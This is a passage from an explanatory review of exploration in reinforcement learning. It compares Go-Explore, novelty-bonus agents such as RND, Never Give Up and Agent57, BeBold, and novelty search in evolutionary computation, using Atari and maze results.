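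Ecoffet and colleagues replaced the human recording with demonstrations from ten separate runs of the exploration phase. At the start of each episode, the program picks one at random. The agent also sometimes practises from the normal start of the game. Training itself takes place under sticky actions.

They changed the treatment of rewards too. Atari agents usually train on clipped rewards, which count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. On Pitfall that would make a small penalty as important as a treasure, although the treasures average 3,500 points. The exploration phase has already revealed how large the rewards in a game are, so the group multiplies them all by

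m = 10/μ,

where μ is the average size of the discounted future reward along the demonstrations. If μ is 2,000 points, every reward shrinks by a factor of 200, and a treasure stays far more valuable than a penalty is costly.

### Scores on eleven games

Training a robust policy takes a lot of computation, so the group did so for only eleven games. Researchers considered these games hard to explore, or the best algorithms still scored below the average human on them. The final tests combined sticky actions with a random wait at the start. Each trained score averages five training runs, with 1,000 test games per run. The exploration scores average 50 runs in the deterministic game. All of these scores come from the version with shrunken frames.

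| Game | Average human | Best earlier algorithm | Go-Explore, exploration phase | Go-Explore, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 11,618 | 24,758 | 43,791 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 0 | 6,945 | 6,954 |
| Berzerk | 2,630 | 1,383 | 131,216 | 197,376 |
| Bowling | 160 | 69 | 247 | 260 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 10,166 | 613,815 | 1,422,628 |
| Freeway | 30 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
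| Gravitar | 3,351 | 3,906 | 13,385 | 7,588 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 26,364 | 60,529 | 95,756 |
| Skiing | −4,336 | −10,386 | −4,242 | −3,660 |
| Solaris | 12,326 | 3,282 | 20,306 | 19,671 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 1,916 | 3,074 | 2,281 |

The trained policies beat the average human on all eleven games. They also beat the best earlier algorithm on ten and tied it on Freeway, where both reached the maximum score. On Montezuma's Revenge they scored nearly four times the previous best, but on Pitfall they scored only about 8% above the average human.

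The policy often scored higher than the routes it learned from. The group says this is because the agent can follow the best of its ten demonstrations, and because training is better than random search at picking up small extra rewards. But the policy scored lower than those routes on Gravitar, Solaris and Venture. On Gravitar the score dropped by over 40%, which fits the trouble Salimans and Chen had with that game.

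These results took 30 billion frames per game (40 billion for Solaris), including the ten exploration runs. Thirty billion frames is about 16 years of continuous play. Other large systems of the time used similar amounts, but many older algorithms trained on far fewer frames. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that many of these algorithms showed signs of having stopped improving.

Go-Explore's exploration phase alone found routes that scored above the human average on all 55 Atari games tested. It ran for 5 to 15 billion frames on Pitfall, Skiing and Private Eye, instead of the usual 2 billion. The routes also scored higher than the best learning algorithms on 85.5% of the games, but that comparison favours Go-Explore because its routes are fixed lists of moves in a deterministic game and never have to deal with sticky actions.

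Scores were much higher with chosen features than with shrunken frames. On Montezuma's Revenge the trained policies averaged 1,731,645 points, about 40 times as many as with shrunken frames and more than the human world record of 1.2 million. On Pitfall they averaged 102,571 out of a possible 112,000, about 15 times as many. Both averages come from ten training runs under the same test conditions. The exploration phase discovered all 255 rooms of Pitfall and reached the end of level 3 in Montezuma's Revenge. After that, the standard limit of 400,000 frames per game held down the Montezuma's Revenge score. Without the limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million points in about 58 hours of play.

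The definition of a cell therefore mattered a great deal, at least on these two games. An archive prevents the agent from forgetting places it has reached, but it records all places in the same cell as one.

In the group's 2019 preprint, Go-Explore averaged just over 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without chosen features and more than 650,000 with them. On Pitfall, it averaged almost 60,000 with chosen features. By 2021, the Montezuma's Revenge score without features had barely changed, while both scores with features had risen considerably.

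### Returning with a policy

Loading a saved state can mislead the search when the real task involves chance. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. The search can cross the highway step by step from saved states because it keeps each step that succeeds by luck. This route is shorter than the one over the overpass, so it replaces the safe route in the archive. But no policy could follow it reliably, since the traffic differs each time. The group didn't find this a major obstacle in Atari games.

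Policy-based Go-Explore avoids the problem by making the agent play its way back, with sticky actions on throughout training. It uses a goal-conditioned policy, a network that receives a target cell as an extra input and chooses actions to reach it. Distant targets worked poorly in early experiments, so the agent follows the chain of cells along the stored route. For cell C in the small maze, it would receive the targets D, E, F and C in turn. It gets a reward of 1 for each target it reaches, except the last, which gives 3. Reaching any of the nine cells after the current target also counts, so the agent can take a shortcut or recover from a small deviation without returning to the exact path.

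Early successes at a difficult obstacle are rare, and the network might learn little from them. The group therefore added self-imitation learning, in which one in sixteen of the program's parallel copies of the agent replays a stored route instead of playing. The network makes a recorded action more likely in proportion to

max(0, R − V),

where R is the discounted reward that followed the action in the recording and V is what the network expected from that state. If R was 5 and V was 2, the action gets a weight of 3. If R was 1, the recording has nothing to teach at that point and the weight is 0.

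Raising the policy's entropy when the agent is overdue addresses derailment. On the way back, the agent is overdue once it has taken more actions between two cells than the stored route did. During exploration, it is overdue after 50 steps without reaching a new cell. If it makes no progress for a further 1,000 steps on the way back, the episode ends.

Having a policy also changes how the agent explores after it returns to a cell. It takes random actions in half of its bursts and uses the policy to pursue new targets in the other half. The target is sometimes a neighbouring cell, which may not be in the archive yet, and more often a cell elsewhere in the archive. The two methods found about equally many new cells at the start of training, but by the end the policy had found roughly four times as many as random actions on both games. Once the network has learned to climb a ladder or jump a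 gap, it can do so in a new room, whereas random actions have to find the solution again each time. The agent also discovered new cells on the way back, about twice as many as through random actions after arrival.

Using chosen features for its cells, policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Each score averages ten runs, which were still improving when they ended. On Montezuma's Revenge, the group ended each episode at the first lost life to avoid an emulator bug. Both scores are far below those of the version that also uses chosen features but loads saved states. However, the Montezuma's Revenge score is about eight times the previous best, and the Pitfall score is about three times the human average, so archive and return can work without saved states.

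### DTSIL

*Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) builds independently on the 2019 version of Go-Explore and presents a similar method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL). DTSIL stores the best route to each group of similar states, picks a route with probability proportional to 1/√n, and trains a network to follow it. The network takes a stretch of the route as input, whereas the network in policy-based Go-Explore is given only the next cell. The agent earns a small reward for reaching any of the next few states on the route. At the end of the route, this reward stops and the agent explores at random.

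Early in training, DTSIL mostly picks rarely visited states, and later it mostly picks the routes with the highest scores, whereas policy-based Go-Explore keeps exploring throughout.

A small maze experiment shows why the stored routes need to be diverse. Two apples near the start are worth 1 point each, and gold worth 10 points lies beyond rocky ground, where each step subtracts 0.05 points. The best possible total is 8.5. An agent that imitated only its highest-scoring past episodes kept collecting the apples and averaged 2 points. An agent with a count bonus sometimes found the gold but couldn't reach it reliably, and averaged 4. DTSIL stored routes across the rocks even while those routes were losing points, and it learned to score about 8.5.

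In the Atari comparison, the agent with only a count bonus received the same information about its position as DTSIL. After 3.2 billion frames, that agent averaged 12,338 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 0 on Pitfall, while DTSIL, with the same kind of bonus added, averaged 22,616 and 12,446. The supplement to *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (2020) reports that the agent with only the bonus never completed the first level, which DTSIL usually did. Giving an agent its position was therefore not enough. However, these averages come from three runs each, and the runs differed widely depending on whether the agent found one of the large rewards.

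Ecoffet and colleagues report that their policy-based version beat DTSIL by roughly 18,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 on Pitfall after the same 3.2 billion frames. They attribute much of the lead to exploring with the policy and to raising entropy only when the agent is stuck, but they did not add either feature to DTSIL to test this. They also say that DTSIL was tested without sticky actions, which made its task easier, but Guo and colleagues write that their Atari games used sticky actions. The supplement describes experiments with a random delay at the start and others with sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the 2019 version of the DTSIL paper, so the sticky-action experiments may have come later.

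## The view that better novelty rewards are enough

Other researchers, many of them at DeepMind, tried to repair the novelty bonus instead of adding an archive. Like earlier agents, theirs start every episode at the beginning of the game and learn from task reward plus a bonus, but this bonus keeps rewarding them for travelling to a frontier.

### Random network distillation

Much of this work builds on random network distillation (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018. RND uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x) that have no meaning in themselves. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent sees and learns to produce the same numbers. The bonus for a screen is the predictor's squared error,

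‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. The error is small on familiar screens, because the predictor has practised on many like them, and larger on new ones. The bonus therefore behaves much like a visit count, but it also works when no screen ever repeats exactly.

A predictor that learned to copy the target perfectly would have no error, even on new screens. Burda and colleagues tested for this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error was high after few examples and fell as the number grew, so the predictor did not generalise too far.

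Earlier bonuses often used the error in predicting the next screen, which leads to the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for failed predictions can spend its time watching television static, because static never becomes predictable. RND avoids this because the target's output is fully determined by the current screen. When Burda and colleagues made the predictor forecast features of the next screen instead, the agent averaged only 400 points on Montezuma's Revenge. It went back and forth between two rooms, because sticky actions made it impossible to predict which side of the boundary it would end up on.

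They also let the bonus count beyond the end of a game. If it stopped at "game over", an agent might never try a risky jump towards a secret room, because failing would end its future bonuses. In experiments without any task reward, agents found more rooms when novelty in later games counted too, and one run found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

RND's bonus still fades for good as the predictor learns, so the policy must use each bonus before it disappears. Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, which gave the policy more experience while the bonus faded at the same rate. The average score rose to 10,070 points with 1,024 copies. But once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a skull or stepping between laser gates, possibly because such dangerous moments were rare in its experience. Burda and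 colleagues concluded that RND is good enough for local exploration, such as learning what an object does, but not for plans that require coordinated decisions over a long time, such as saving keys.

A more recent variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), samples the target's output from a normal distribution. The sampling is meant to make the bonus more consistent, and it allows a mathematical analysis of how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold when one network produces them all.

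### Never Give Up

To keep the bonus from fading for good, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, gave their agent, also called Never Give Up, a second kind of novelty that starts afresh in every episode. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It reduces the screen to a short summary. The network that produces the summaries trains by guessing which action the agent took between two consecutive screens, so it tends to ignore anything the agent can't influence.
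2. It compares the summary with those stored since the episode began, and finds the ten most similar.
3. It gives each of the ten a similarity score. A near-identical summary counts as almost one visit, and a clearly different one as almost none. The sum of the scores is an estimate of n, the number of visits in this episode, and the episodic bonus is roughly 1/√n.
4. It multiplies this bonus by a factor between 1 and 5, which depends on how large the RND error is compared with its usual size.
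5. It stores the new summary. At the end of the episode, it wipes the memory.

The factor in step 4 never falls below 1, so a place the agent has visited thousands of times still gives the full episodic bonus on the first visit of each episode. In the two mazes, an agent with an ordinary count bonus earns 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 for walking the 50 known cells of the West maze. If the count restarts every episode, the agent earns 50 for the same walk, and the unexplored cell at the end can give up to five times as much as a known one. The agent therefore has a reason to keep walking the route, and the walks supply data that help the network retain it.

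The way a novelty reward summarises screens also matters. Badia and colleagues built random mazes whose walls changed colour at every step, so no screen repeated. Their agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could and then backtrack. An RND agent learned only to avoid the walls, because even stepping back and forth between two positions produced new screens.

The drawback of a bonus that never fades is that the agent never stops exploring. Never Give Up addresses this by training 32 policies in one network. Each maximises task reward plus β times the novelty bonus, with β ranging from 0 to 0.3. The policies with a high β explore, while the one with β = 0 maximises only task reward and is used for testing. That policy benefits from the others' exploration because all 32 share network weights.

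After 35 billion frames, the agent averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall. Badia and colleagues believe it was the first to score above zero on that game without human demonstrations, hand-made features or manipulation of the game's state. It visited an average of 46 rooms per episode and crossed 14 before it reached the first treasure. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 10,400 points, no more than a comparable agent with RND alone. The most exploratory policy averaged 16,800 there, so the network had found ways to score that the β = 0 policy did not learn to use.

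### Lifelong and episodic novelty

Never Give Up combines lifelong novelty, which fades over training, with episodic novelty, which returns in every episode. Its experiments show what each kind of novelty contributes. All the agents in the table build on R2D2, a DeepMind successor to DQN with a memory of earlier steps. Each agent trained for 35 billion frames, and the scores are averages of three runs.

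| Novelty bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| Lifelong (RND) | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| Episodic | 3,000 | 7,700 | 40,500 |
| Both | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

Lifelong novelty mattered most on Montezuma's Revenge, and episodic novelty on Pitfall. Badia and colleagues suggest that lifelong novelty does little on Pitfall because many rooms look alike, so a new room earns only a small bonus. The on-screen timer also creates false novelty. On Montezuma's Revenge, a purely episodic bonus may fail because revisiting familiar rooms earns as much as attempting a difficult jump into a new one. The gap on Private Eye looks larger than it is because, above 40,000 points, almost all the remaining score comes from two rewards of about 30,000 each.

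The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the agents with episodic novelty trained 32 policies and the others trained only one. The number of policies affected scores on Pitfall, but more policies did not always help. Versions with two or eight policies scored slightly below zero, while a version with one averaged 9,400.

Wiping the memory after every episode leaves one form of detachment in place. If an agent can take only one of two options in an episode, the episodic bonus doesn't encourage it to try the other one next time. Badia and colleagues tested a memory that lasted for three episodes on Montezuma's Revenge. They also replaced the learned summaries with the agent's position, room, level and number of keys, read directly from the game's RAM. The agent then used its keys on different doors in each of the three episodes. At the end of training it averaged 14,660 points in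 the first episode and 34,040 in the third, where it consistently reached the second level. With learned summaries, the agent didn't vary its choice of doors this way, probably because the summaries contained too little information about keys. Like Go-Explore, a bonus agent did much better when programmers chose which features it used.

### Agent57 and MEME

Never Give Up collected equal amounts of experience with all its policies, although some games need far more exploration than others. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, added a bandit, a simple algorithm for choosing between options with unknown payoffs. Before each episode, the bandit picks one of the 32 policies. Half the time it picks at random, and otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of

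μ + c/√N,

where μ is the policy's average game score over the last 160 episodes, N is how often the bandit chose it in that period, and c is a constant. The second term gives rarely used policies another chance. Novelty plays no part in μ, so exploratory policies get more episodes only if they also score well. On some games, such as Gravitar, the best choice moved from exploratory to exploitative policies during training.

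The policies also differ in how much they discount future rewards. With Never Give Up's highest discount factor, 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 5% of its weight. Agent57 uses discount factors up to 0.9999, at which the same reward keeps about 90%. This matters on Skiing, where the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the end of the run.

Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. It beat the benchmark on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play, to do so on Skiing. Its novelty bonus only partly explains its success. R2D2 with no novelty bonus, but with a bandit that chose between discount factors, beat the benchmark on 54 games, compared with 51 for Never Give Up.

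Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, then reduced the number of frames needed from 78 billion to 390 million. Their agent, MEME, keeps Agent57's basic design but learns more from each frame. For instance, each episode trains all the policies, not just the one that played it. Other changes stabilise the value estimates so that the agent can update them faster. Agent57 therefore needed many of its frames because it learned slowly, not because it explored with a bonus.

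### Comparison with Go-Explore

Using shrunken frames and a similar training budget, Go-Explore scored about four times as high as Never Give Up on Montezuma's Revenge, but Never Give Up scored about 20% higher on Pitfall and 4% higher on Private Eye.

The bonus agents had easier tests in two respects. Go-Explore's trained policies faced sticky actions, and its designers compared them only with algorithms tested the same way, so they listed the best earlier score on Pitfall as 0 and left out Never Give Up's 8,400. Badia and colleagues also reported the highest average an agent reached at any point in training, which can overstate the performance of a method whose scores fluctuate.

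In other respects the bonus agents had the harder task. They never loaded a saved state, and they used the same settings for all 57 games. Kapturowski and colleagues object that Go-Explore relies on a method of shrinking frames that is "highly specific to Atari". Policy-based Go-Explore also avoids saved states, but it relies on hand-chosen features. MEME's 390 million frames are how long it took to pass the average human, while Go-Explore's 30 billion are a fixed training budget, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

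### BeBold

A bonus can also reward only the step across the edge of the explored region. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *BeBold*, propose this as a remedy for detachment, and later developed it into a method called NovelD. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its bonus is

max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0),

where N is the number of visits over the whole of training. A step between two familiar states earns almost nothing, and so does a step between two equally new ones. A step from a state with 400 visits to a new one earns 1 − 1/400, or nearly 1. The agent gets the bonus only on its first visit to s′ in an episode, so it can't collect it repeatedly by stepping back and forth. On large tasks, RND errors take the place of 1/N.

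The total no longer depends on the length of the route. Suppose the visit counts along a corridor fall from 400 to 100, 25, 4 and finally 1. The agent earns 0.0075, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.75 for the four steps, a total of 0.9975. The intermediate terms cancel, so a corridor ten times as long would give the same total if its counts also fell steadily from 400 to 1. With an ordinary count bonus, a longer corridor gives a larger total reward. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent may therefore exhaust one long corridor, move to another, return to the first, and leave a third unexplored for a very long time.

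They tested this in four corridors that start from the same point, with no task reward. The table gives the number of visits to each corridor, averaged over four runs.

| Bonus | Length 40 | Length 10 | Length 30 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counts | 66,000 | 8,000 | 23,000 | 13,000 |
| RND | 200 | 70,000 | 200 | 26,000 |
| BeBold with exact counts | 26,000 | 28,000 | 25,000 | 29,000 |

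A larger test, again with no task reward, used seven rooms connected by doors in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. RND reached the second room sooner, but BeBold discovered all seven within 5 million steps, while RND was still stuck in the fifth after nearly 10 million. Maps of the RND bonus showed it shifting back and forth between neighbouring rooms. As the agent explored one room, that room's bonus fell below the previous room's, which drew the agent back.

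This is direct evidence that the shape of a bonus can determine whether an agent gets stuck. However, the test used one fixed layout whose rooms formed a chain, so the agent never had to keep track of several distant frontiers. The corridor experiment is closer to the two mazes, though its corridors were short. BeBold also gives almost no reward along a well-known route. If the network forgot such a route completely, the agent would have little reward to guide it back, whereas Never Give Up would still reward every step along it. BeBold's protection comes from exploring all the frontiers at a similar rate, so that none goes unvisited for long.

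With task reward, BeBold solved 12 of the hardest MiniGrid tasks within 120 million steps, while RND solved two. Giving RND the same first-visit rule helped it solve two more, but it still failed on the harder tasks in that comparison. The rule therefore accounts for some of BeBold's advantage, but less than rewarding the edge of the explored region does. In preliminary runs on Montezuma's Revenge, BeBold reached about 10,000 points after two billion frames, compared with about 6,700 for RND with a similar network. Zhang and colleagues had not yet averaged these results over several runs, and they acknowledge that BeBold is vulnerable to the noisy-TV problem.

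### The cost of adding a bonus

Few Atari games are hard-exploration games, and a bonus that helps on those can lower scores on others. Never Give Up scored 533 on Breakout, against 838 for the same base agent without a bonus. It scored 68,700 against 111,100 on Beam Rider, and −4 against 85 on Ice Hockey. Its median score over all 57 games was about 1,350% of human performance, against 1,450% for the base agent. A single policy that always pursued novelty lost badly at Pong, which the base agent played almost perfectly.

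Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, trace such problems to the practice of adding the bonus to the task reward and learning one value for the sum. The bonus keeps changing as the agent learns, so the value estimates chase a moving target. Old bonuses also persist in those estimates, which can leave the agent oscillating between neighbouring states. And the experimenter has to fix the weight of the bonus before training. Morere and Ramos instead learn a task value Q and an exploration value U separately, and the agent chooses actions by

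Q + κU.

Changing κ takes effect immediately, and setting it to 0 turns exploration off without any retraining.

Agent57 uses a similar separation, and a small experiment shows why it helps. An agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room of 15 by 15 cells, and touching the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. Maximising score means going straight to the coin, while maximising novelty means avoiding it and visiting every other cell. When a single network learned both behaviours, the score-seeking policy got worse as the weight of novelty increased. Using two separate networks largely solved the problem. On the Atari game Surround, where capturing the opponent sends the player back to the start, the same change raised the score from the level of random play to nearly the maximum. Novelty rewards therefore don't have to cause the losses seen on other games, but preventing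 those losses took more than a better bonus.

### Novelty that teaches the agent nothing

The noisy-TV problem arises when a novelty bonus rewards randomness as if it were the agent's ignorance. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a bonus may never fade, and may then permanently bias the policy away from the best behaviour. They favour rewarding information gain, the reduction in the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. They prove that this bonus shrinks to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. But the agent needs a model of its environment that also estimates its own uncertainty, and Badia and colleagues avoided predictive models because learning them from screens is computationally demanding and error-prone.

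*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) raises a more general criticism by asking whether an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly would gather the most useful evidence. The paper defines one way of acting as exploring better than another if its records are enough to simulate what the other would have recorded, in every world the agent considers possible, and the reverse is not true.

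Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. Playing keeps the display on, which shows random digits and colours generated by a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm either way. Inspecting is the better exploration, because the agent could generate the random digits itself. An agent that chose to play can't work out whether the alarm will ever ring, since after any period of silence it might still ring later.

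But a count bonus favours playing. With a bonus of 1/√n, 100 observations earn at most about 20 in total when the display is off, because nearly all of them are the same. When the display is on, the agent can spread its observations over several symbols and earn about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any horizon of at least 64 observations, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. Rewards for surprising observations lead to the same choice. They do not analyse RND, but it probably has the same weakness to the extent that it behaves like a count.

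Rewarding changes in belief is safer, but some ways of measuring those changes still favour learning less. Suppose an agent can learn the results of four coin flips at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. One bonus adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the 16 possible outcomes. Learning all four results at once earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. Learning a single result halves the possibilities and changes the probabilities by a total of 1, so learning three separately earns 3, and the agent prefers to learn less. Information gain ranks the options correctly, at four bits against three. Viteri and colleagues prove that maximising total information gain always favours better exploration if the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some probability from the start.

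These results apply to perfect maximisers, whereas an agent in training never reaches the maximum and learns from everything it sees on the way. Viteri and colleagues make no claim about training performance. Experiments are needed to show how closely novelty matches progress in real games, and Never Give Up provides some evidence. Trained on novelty alone, its agent beat the average human on Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders. Adding task reward raised the average score from 3,400 to 10,400 on Montezuma's Revenge and from 600 to 8,400 on Pitfall.

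## The view that the reward itself misleads

Never Give Up scored far higher when it pursued the task reward as well as novelty. On other tasks, though, the reward stops an agent from exploring. Such an agent could remember every frontier and still never visit one, because everything it has learned from the reward steers it away from them. This idea is older than deep reinforcement learning and comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve solutions through selection and random variation.

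### Deception in genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, often written as strings of bits. It gives each one a score, called its fitness, and builds the next generation from the fittest by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and flipping a few bits at random (mutation). In 1987, David Goldberg called a problem deceptive if its good short pieces do not combine into the best whole, as Lehman and Stanley recount in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011).

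A string of three bits is enough to show how a reward can mislead. Suppose 000 scores 4, any string with one 1 scores 2, any string with two 1s scores 0, and 111, the best string, scores 5. Strings that begin with 0 still average 2 points, while those that begin with 1 average 1.75, and the same is true of the other two positions. A small population that happens to start without 111 therefore tends to fill up with 000. Crossover between identical strings produces nothing new, so only mutation can still find 111. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, all three flip together in one copy out of a million. In evolutionary computation, premature convergence means this loss of variety before the population has found the best solution.

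One remedy is fitness sharing, which Goldberg and Richardson proposed in the same year. Similar candidates split their fitness. If ten similar candidates each have a fitness of 100, they count as only 10 apiece, and a lone candidate with a fitness of 40 produces more offspring than any of them. Lehman and Stanley object that the search still follows fitness, and that candidates can differ in structure but behave alike. For example, ten neural networks with different wiring may all steer a robot into the same corner.

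Some researchers thought the field overemphasised deception, while Darrell Whitley concluded in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging. Lehman and Stanley define deception more loosely than Goldberg does, calling a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows fitness is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Almost any failure counts as deception under that definition, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change the reward but not the rest of the algorithm.

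### How novelty search works

In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed novelty search, an algorithm that ignores progress towards the goal and rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones. The aim is to preserve stepping stones, intermediate solutions that lead to the goal without looking like progress towards it. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, so you have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, they add that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of progress helps in choosing the next step.

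Novelty search works as follows:

1. The programmer chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For a robot in a maze, it can be the position where the robot stopped.
2. The algorithm tries out each candidate and records its description.
3. It finds the k most similar descriptions in the current population and in an archive of earlier behaviours. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from them.
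4. The candidates with the highest novelty reproduce.
5. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold enters the archive.

The novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μᵢ is its ith nearest neighbour and the sum runs over all k of them. In the maze experiments, dist is the squared distance between two final positions. Take k = 3 and a robot that stops in a dead end 5 units from the goal, where earlier robots stopped 1, 1 and 2 units away from it. Its novelty is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A second robot stops 60 units from the goal, in a corridor where the nearest earlier robots are 20, 25 and 30 units away. Its novelty is about 642. Selection for closeness to the goal favours the first robot, and selection for novelty favours the second.

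The archive keeps the population from being scored as novel for returning to a region it has already covered. Unlike Go-Explore's archive, which holds states to return to, it holds descriptions to compare against. Novelty search also scores a candidate's behaviour over a whole trial, whereas an intrinsic reward scores each state along the way.

Seeking novelty can lead to skill because simple behaviours run out. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once it has tried them, it has to stay upright for longer to do anything new.

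### The deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in two mazes. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that detected the direction of the goal, and a small neural network controlled its movements. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections. One version selected robots for how close to the goal they stopped, another for the novelty of their final position, and a third at random. All other settings were the same.

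Both mazes had dead ends near the goal. In the hard one, a successful robot had to travel through places where its fitness was much lower. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze within 250,000 trials. The third maze is the hard one with two of its outer walls removed.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
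| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, without outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the enclosed hard maze, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than selecting them at random. NEAT already includes a form of fitness sharing, so fitness sharing was not enough to solve the problem here. Novelty search and selection for closeness both always solved the medium maze, but selection for closeness needed about three times as many trials. In a separate test, two-legged robots evolved with novelty search walked an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for those selected by distance walked.

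*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used even harder mazes, with 100 runs per method. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved neither of the two hardest mazes. Novelty search solved one in 85 runs and the other in 48. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from what is expected based on recent generations, solved them in 99 and 67 runs. The deceptive maze remains a standard benchmark, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still describes behaviour by final position.

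These experiments are stronger evidence than the thought experiment about two mazes, because the same algorithm succeeded or failed depending on what it rewarded. But they used mazes designed to be deceptive, so the results do not show how common such problems are.

### The choice of behaviour description

Removing two walls from the maze nearly eliminated the advantage of novelty search. In the open maze, a robot can earn novelty by wandering across the empty space outside in a slightly different direction from the others, which teaches it nothing about mazes. Mouret and Clune (*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, 2015) likewise write that novelty search works poorly when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

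But size alone does not explain this. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per trial, the description grew from two numbers to 400, yet novelty search still consistently solved the enclosed hard maze and was not significantly slower. The walls probably matter more than the length of the description, because a robot in an enclosed maze has to learn to get past them before it can stop anywhere new.

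They also made the description coarser. With a grid that distinguished only 16 places, the search took about three times as long but still succeeded. When the description was the robot's distance from the goal, the search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Two robots at the same distance then counted as identical even if one was in a dead end and the other on the right route, so the search could overlook a stepping stone.

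The two researchers reply that searching by fitness did no better in the open maze, and that they never claimed novelty search was better in general. They expect it to struggle where nothing limits the possible behaviours, as in pattern classification. For such cases they suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet some minimum requirement. Novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they also suggest passing its best candidates to an ordinary search for final tuning.

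This is a fair defence of the method, but the programmer must still choose how to describe the agent's behaviour. Final position works well in a maze because the goal is a position. When nobody knows what a task's stepping stones have in common, choosing a useful description may be as hard as designing a reward that doesn't mislead.

### Novelty in deep reinforcement learning

The early experiments used small networks. Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added novelty to evolution strategies (ES), a method that can train deep networks. ES makes many slightly altered copies of a network, plays an episode with each, and shifts the network's weights towards the copies that scored best. The group tested three alternatives to reward alone: novelty alone, an equal mix of the two, and an adaptive mix that scores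 each copy by

w × reward + (1 − w) × novelty.

The adaptive version starts with w = 1, so only reward counts. It lowers w when performance stops improving and raises it when performance improves again. All three versions trained five networks side by side.

In one test, a simulated humanoid earned reward for walking forward, with a three-sided enclosure in front of its starting point. When trained on reward alone, it walked into the enclosure and got stuck in all ten runs. When trained on novelty alone, it avoided getting stuck but made slow progress. With the adaptive mix of reward and novelty, it first got stuck, then escaped as the weight of novelty grew, and ended with the highest reward. Without the enclosure, training on reward alone worked better than training on novelty alone or on an equal mix of the two.

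The Atari results follow a similar pattern. The table gives the median of five runs on five of the twelve games, with DQN for comparison.

| Game | Reward alone | Novelty alone | Equal mix | Adaptive mix | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 4,163 |
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 1,000 |
| Q*bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 11,241 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 | 4,806 |
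| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

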